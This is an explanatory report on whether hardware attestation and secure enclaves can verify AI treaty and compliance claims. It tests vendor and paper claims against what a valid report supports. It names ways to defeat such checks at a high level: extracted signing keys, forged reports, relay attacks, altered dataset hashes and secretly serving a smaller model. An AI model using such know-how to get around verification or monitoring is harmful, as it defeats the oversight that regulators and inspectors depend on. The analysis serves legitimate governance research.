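In each of the three established uses, one party can limit the accepted software to a manageable number of versions, and a failed check has an automatic consequence, such as a locked disk. The verifier either has no reason to expect an attack from the person holding the hardware or can tolerate an occasional successful one.

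### What carries over to AI

The scaling problem should be much smaller in an AI data centre than on home PCs, because a provider can run the same few images on thousands of servers, and T needs only one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) proposes that vendors either undergo one audit that all their customers can rely on or publish their software so that anyone can inspect it. If a provider runs four images that change monthly, reviewers have 48 images a year to examine, whether it has 1,000 servers or 10,000. That is a lot of work, but it is limited, whereas people can install any software on their PCs.

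Having few images does not help if reviewers cannot inspect their contents. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a cloud operator can judge its own hardware and software because it controls the suppliers and the update process, while its customers can see little of either. It also concedes that opaque hashes provide no assurance if a state compels the provider to install a compromised build. A treaty inspector could face a provider under such pressure, or one owned by the state.

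TPM attestation offers much less protection when the host is the adversary. Sailer and colleagues excluded direct hardware attacks from the start, and the chip's makers promised only limited resistance to them. Enclaves add memory encryption, but the rival still has physical possession of the machine. The closest precedent is phones held by hostile users, and keys leaked from those. Film services can tolerate such leaks, but the testing body has only one score, and a rival state might spend a great deal to falsify it.

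False alarms would matter more as well. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one wrong attestation result could condemn hardware worth millions, and that large AI supercomputers have almost no spare capacity. Suppose a site has 5,000 chips, each checked daily, and untampered chips fail one check in 1,000 because of bugs. Inspectors would receive about five false alarms a day, or 1,800 a year. An operator can restart a failed server, but a treaty inspector would have to decide whether each failure was a violation. The failure rate would have to be much lower before the parties could penalize a failed check.

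People still disagree about whether the record is encouraging. The Trusted Computing Group, whose members sell the technology, calls attestation the best way to provide strong authenticity and transparency. Niemi and colleagues, who work for Huawei, observed that researchers had studied attestation for almost 20 years before many of its ideas gained wider attention in industry. They also observed that attestation can be only as secure as the underlying hardware.

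The dispute over user control has also returned. At least one supporter of strict AI limits would like every new high-end GPU to run only approved software, as iPhones run only approved apps. Opponents reply that enclaves and secure boot have protected copyright and business models against users for decades, and that nothing good can come of building on them. This objection is weaker for data-centre chips than for home PCs, because the restricted owners would mostly be large companies. However, whoever approved the software for every AI chip would have more power than critics in 2002 feared Microsoft would gain, and an agreement would have to settle who that would be and who could overrule them.

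## Where do AI verification proposals claim more than attestation supports?

Early advocates of the TPM expected it to let organisations rely on one another's computers, but it fell short. Some recent writing about AI expresses similar hopes for enclaves. We can test such claims against the six premises behind a valid report. The first four concern the chip's key, its firmware, the reference value and the report's freshness. The fifth is that the GPU is tied to the measured software, and the sixth is that no other code can put a result in the report.

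Several of the statements below come with a qualification that is easy to lose when someone quotes the strongest sentence alone.

### From startup to behaviour

*Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey of ways to govern AI models in use, defines an enclave as hardware that can prove how it started, which code it runs and "the integrity of the computation it performs". Premises 1 to 4 support the first claim. They don't support the second, because the code may have changed since the enclave started (see "Does a launch measurement show what is running later?"), or the third, because a report is still valid when a defective GPU has corrupted the result.

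According to the same definition, an outside verifier can also confirm which model produced a given output. But the paper lists this ability again as a separate mechanism, a certificate that would tie each output to its input, the model's weights and the enclave's configuration. The paper's scale puts enclave attestation roughly two to three years from use in ordinary AI services, and the certificate roughly five to ten. Someone who read only the definition would expect the certificate's guarantee in two to three years. The estimate of five to ten years may be too cautious for small models, since the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues already ties single answers to a model's hash.

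*AI Attestation*, an undated page from Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, also overstates what attestation proves. It says successful attestation proves "the intended code is actually running unmodified", though the same answer opens by correctly limiting the proof to "a specific point in time". For most deployments that point is the launch, so attestation doesn't prove that the code running later is unmodified.

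*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that attestation "can do more than verify enclave identity at launch". It calls two systems, TALOS and Keyfort, part of the foundation for binding a frontier model to one approved deployment, but they are only a small part at that scale. TALOS, a research system, monitors a program's control flow while an enclave moves from one machine to another. It has prototypes for Intel SGX and for Keystone, an enclave design for RISC-V processors, neither of which protects work on a GPU. Keyfort paused an enclave for 0.7 seconds to move it with up to 16 kilobytes of state. A 60-gigabyte model would be more than three million times larger.

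### Identity and safety

NVIDIA heads the documentation for its attestation services "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure" and describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Further down, NVIDIA claims only that attestation proves a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, which is close to what a valid GPU report supports. Whether a machine operates as intended also depends on its software. An authentic, unmodified machine can still produce wrong scores if T's scoring code misreads M's answers.

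RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide, defines attestation as "technical assurances about relevant properties of a system", and gives a model's performance, fairness and robustness as examples. It cites ModelOp, a company that sells AI governance software and uses "attestation" to mean documents that record a model's approved use or annual review. The appendix lists Intel's and AMD's enclaves alongside such governance products.

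The word "attestation" therefore covers both a chip's signature over some hashes and a person's signature under a statement. Treating them as the same makes the person's opinion seem as well supported as the chip's signature. A hash contains no information about fairness. An enclave can run a fairness test and sign the result, much as T does for capabilities, but the assurance depends on how good the test is. For example, the guardrail that missed 46 per cent of unsafe messages also came with valid proofs.

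### What a true statement leaves out

Fortanix says attestation can prove which model is serving a user's requests. It argues that the measurement includes the model's weights, so the user can compare it with the measurement of the model they agreed to use.

This is nearly right for a model whose weights are public, because the user can download the file and compute the hash. For a secret model such as M, the user gets the expected hash from the provider. A match shows that the provider loaded the file it named, and perhaps that this is the same file as last week. Even a user who checks every session learns nothing about the model other people get (see "Is the attested model the one that matters?").

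*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives, as one example of what a developer might prove, that it kept a prohibited dataset out of training. A signed record of one training run could list the hash of every input file, but the developer could have changed one character in each prohibited file to give it a new hash. It could also have trained on the dataset in an earlier run and started the attested run from the resulting weights. The paper presents the example as a possibility and says enclaves need further research before they are good enough for governance.

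Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) word a similar claim more carefully in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with an open-source "guarantee processor", which would see the data passing in and out and sign claims about the chip's use. A state could use these devices, called flexHEGs, to show that no model above some compute threshold "has ever been trained on a particular set of flexHEG devices". This claim does not cover chips outside the set.

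### Whose signature is it?

NVIDIA calls attestation "independent confirmation", which is fair for a cloud customer because the evidence does not depend on the cloud operator's word. But a government that distrusts American companies gains little from it, because the evidence depends on NVIDIA, which also runs the service that checks the reports.

Fortanix tells customers that "you don't have to trust any software layer, administrator or service provider", because the chain of trust starts in the silicon. But the customer still has to trust several layers of software, including Intel's TDX module, the GPU's firmware and the driver that connects the GPU to the processor.

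Anthropic and Google also sign records of a model's reasoning, so that their systems can recognise a record when a customer sends it back. *Beyond Training* classes these signatures as something a provider can check for itself, as distinct from evidence that outsiders can verify. If the rival signed M's score with its own key, the testing body would know that the rival had sent the score and that nobody had altered it on the way, but it would have no new reason to believe the score.

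### Curious operators and hostile states

Many enclave customers worry about a cloud employee looking at their data, but an owner with a laboratory and years to work on the chip is a different problem. Fortanix claims that a key in silicon "can't be extracted or replicated without physically destroying the chip", and it calls forged reports unrealistic. But TEE.fail extracted signing keys from working servers, and Fabricked forged reports without touching the hardware. Fortanix also claims that a nonce stops someone from using one device's report to win trust for another. A nonce stops the reuse of an old report, but not the cuckoo attack, which relays a new one from another device.

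RAND's appendix cites a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". It does not mention that Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their products are meant to withstand.

A paper can also present another paper's design requirement as a property of the design. Petrie and colleagues write that their devices would *have to be* robust against tampering by states, and that "early versions may need to compromise on security". Gomes, citing them, writes that the design *would be* robust against states, and later concludes that even hostile actors who use such chips "would operate under constraints embedded in the physical substrate". He repeats the warning about early versions, and his conclusion assumes that manufacturers build in tamper-resistant modules, but nobody has yet built a module known to resist tampering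 by a state.

### The claims and the missing evidence

| Claim | What a valid report supports | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| An enclave attests the integrity of its computation (*Beyond Training*) | The accepted code started in an enclave on a genuine chip | Controls on changes after launch, and a rerun on another GPU |
| Systems are operating as intended (NVIDIA) | The GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA approves | A review of the software, and a processor report that covers the driver |
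| Attestation gives assurance about fairness or robustness (RAND) | A given test ran and gave a given result | Reasons to think that the test measures the property |
| Attestation proves which model serves a request (Fortanix) | An enclave loaded weights with this hash | A hash of the model from a source other than the provider, and a check of every session |
| A prohibited dataset stayed out of training (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | The declared run used files with these hashes | Records of earlier runs, a search for altered copies, and an account of other chips |
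| Attestation is independent confirmation (NVIDIA) | The chip's maker vouches for the chip | Inspection of the chip, or a second system that does not depend on the same maker |
| Nobody can extract a key from an intact chip (Fortanix) | Someone signed the report with a key that the maker had certified | A guarded site, a minimum firmware version and current revocation data |
| Governed chips constrain hostile owners (Gomes) | Nothing yet, because the hardware is still a proposal | A finished design that has withstood expert attack, and an inventory of older chips |

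Most of the missing evidence comes from inspectors, code reviewers and auditors of records. Attestation reduces how much they have to look at. For example, once the testing body has reviewed an image, it can use attestation to recognise that image on any number of machines.

### Where the governance reports draw the line

Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best", noting that individual researchers with small budgets have defeated those of leading companies. They expect the same of current and next-generation AI chips. Because the same chip both does the work and attests to it, they argue, tighter security can mean delaying or replacing the whole product. If four million H100s turned out to have flawed circuits, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

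They also allow that the existing features may prove "secure enough despite their challenges". To keep the claims apart, they divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that declared models and outputs came about as described
- checking test results and other properties of declared models
- accounting for all the use of known data centres
- ruling out hidden data centres

The exchange over T and M performs the second task for one model and part of the first task. Baker and colleagues add that a perfectly verified score does not show whether the rule's threshold was right.

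Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They call the confidential computing features in existing chips "extremely useful for verification" and see potential for a rapid rollout. But they say attestation can verify software only if the parties have also shown that the hardware beneath it complies. In their scheme, both sides inspect all the hardware, sensors then monitor it continuously, and the sensitive checks run in a neutral data centre that both have verified. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their conclusion that verification "appears to be possible within a few years" depends on the inspections, sensors and neutral site as well as on attestation.

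The two reports disagree less than their tone suggests. Baker and colleagues doubt that a chip can protect itself from its owner, and the proposal by Harack and colleagues relies on a guarded building for that protection. Neither team has a way to check a finished advanced chip without destroying it (see "Can attestation detect counterfeit or altered hardware?"). Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a second system that records network traffic and has its own root of trust, so that a backdoor in the AI chips would not defeat both.

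*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between commercial cheats, well-funded groups and states. It says the gap between existing attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access is "substantial but is narrowing". For a treaty, it recommends a standard of tamper evidence, which nuclear inspectors also rely on. Under this standard, a seal need not keep a state out if it reliably shows that someone has broken in. The paper finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. It cites one estimate that new governance features for AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to get enough of the chips into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

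### Do the published breaks make attestation worthless?

An attestation report still has some value despite Fabricked, Mior, TEE.fail and DDRop. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. But the same expert was among six interviewees who thought that such modules, which are parts of a chip dedicated to security, would make AI chips more secure. Both can be true because a module that skilled researchers can break still stops attackers who lack their skill, time or access.

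Counts of flaws are also hard to interpret. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. That number depends on how hard people looked as well as on how weak the products are. NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, so a low count for its GPUs would be weak evidence that they are secure. Products can also become more secure under repeated attack. People often broke the startup protection of iPhones in the early and mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

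Some papers also describe limits that were real a few years ago but may now be outdated. The April 2026 taxonomy repeats a 2025 statement that GPU enclaves cannot yet handle jobs on several GPUs, and Gomes cites a study reporting that data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the GPU. Neither limit applies to the B200 in confidential mode.

A published break invalidates one assumption behind attestation, but only for certain machines and against attackers who can carry it out. The testing body should distrust a report from an unrepaired server that the rival owns. A hospital that rents a repaired server from a large cloud company still has good evidence that the company runs the agreed software, because few of the company's staff could mount a physical attack and fewer would have a reason to.

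### The case for attestation against a commercial cheat

Attestation is at its strongest when the cheat is a company that wants to save money. Suppose a provider could save 2 million dollars a year by serving some customers a smaller model, and would lose 50 million dollars in contracts if this came out. Without attestation, one engineer can make the switch by changing a setting. With it, the provider needs a forged report or a stolen key, and suppose that this takes five people. If each person who knows has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, then:

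| | People who know | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attestation | 1 | 2% | $1.0 million | $2 million |
| With attestation | 5 | 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% | $4.8 million | $2 million |

In this example, attestation makes the fraud unprofitable but not impossible. It also removes the provider's excuses. A provider that sends requests to a smaller model can blame heavy demand or a configuration error, but it can't plausibly claim to have extracted a signing key by accident. Gomes similarly asks whether a mechanism "meaningfully raises the cost and complexity of evasion", and compares it to a door lock, which stops some burglars but not others.

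The calculation is different for a state, because hiding a dangerous model might be worth far more than 50 million dollars to it and its staff may face prison for talking. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the effect of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

For agreements between states, they recommend several layers of checks, of which features in the chips are only one. Suppose attestation exposes half of all attempts to cheat, recorded network traffic exposes half, and staff expose a fifth. If the three are independent, the chance of catching an attempt is

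1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 80 per cent

Attestation adds a good deal here, because without it the figure would be 60 per cent. But layers can fail together. If three attempts in ten take place at a hidden site, where there are no attested chips and no recorded cables, only staff could expose those, and the overall chance falls to

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 62 per cent

### What laws, programmes and companies rely on

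The best-known rules on training compute rely on developers' own figures. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ operations until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check reported figures in April 2026. *Beyond Training* adds that their thresholds do not cover the compute a model uses after deployment.

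A law that required "attestation" would have to define the term. As ModelOp uses it, a developer could comply with a letter signed by an executive. To require a chip's signature instead, the law would need to specify the measurements, who sets the reference values, how old the firmware may be, and who may run the verifier.

Proposals for export rules come closer to hardware evidence. The Future of Life Institute recommended in 2025 that the US government require continuing licences for chips that power certain frontier models, enforced by tamper-resistant security modules. The government's AI Diffusion Framework would have required some data centres abroad to take extensive security measures from 2026, according to Petrie and colleagues, but the government withdrew the rule in May 2025.

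Companies that rely on attestation mostly use it to support privacy promises, as Meta does for WhatsApp. *Beyond Training* reviewed vendors' documentation from May 2026 and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described an option for running models in enclaves, although Anthropic had co-written a white paper on the subject the year before. Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results cryptographically, so an outsider who receives a score has only the company's own statement.

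The official use closest to the exchange over T and M is a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Baker and colleagues report that the institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations on existing enclave technology. The pilot is evidence that two parties can run a test without showing each other their secrets, but because Anthropic took part willingly, it is not evidence about a developer that wants to falsify the score.

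The April taxonomy describes a framework by Brundage and colleagues for auditing AI developers, which does plan for such a developer. Its highest level of assurance combines attestation with short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive examination of sample chips. Brundage and colleagues call their highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".
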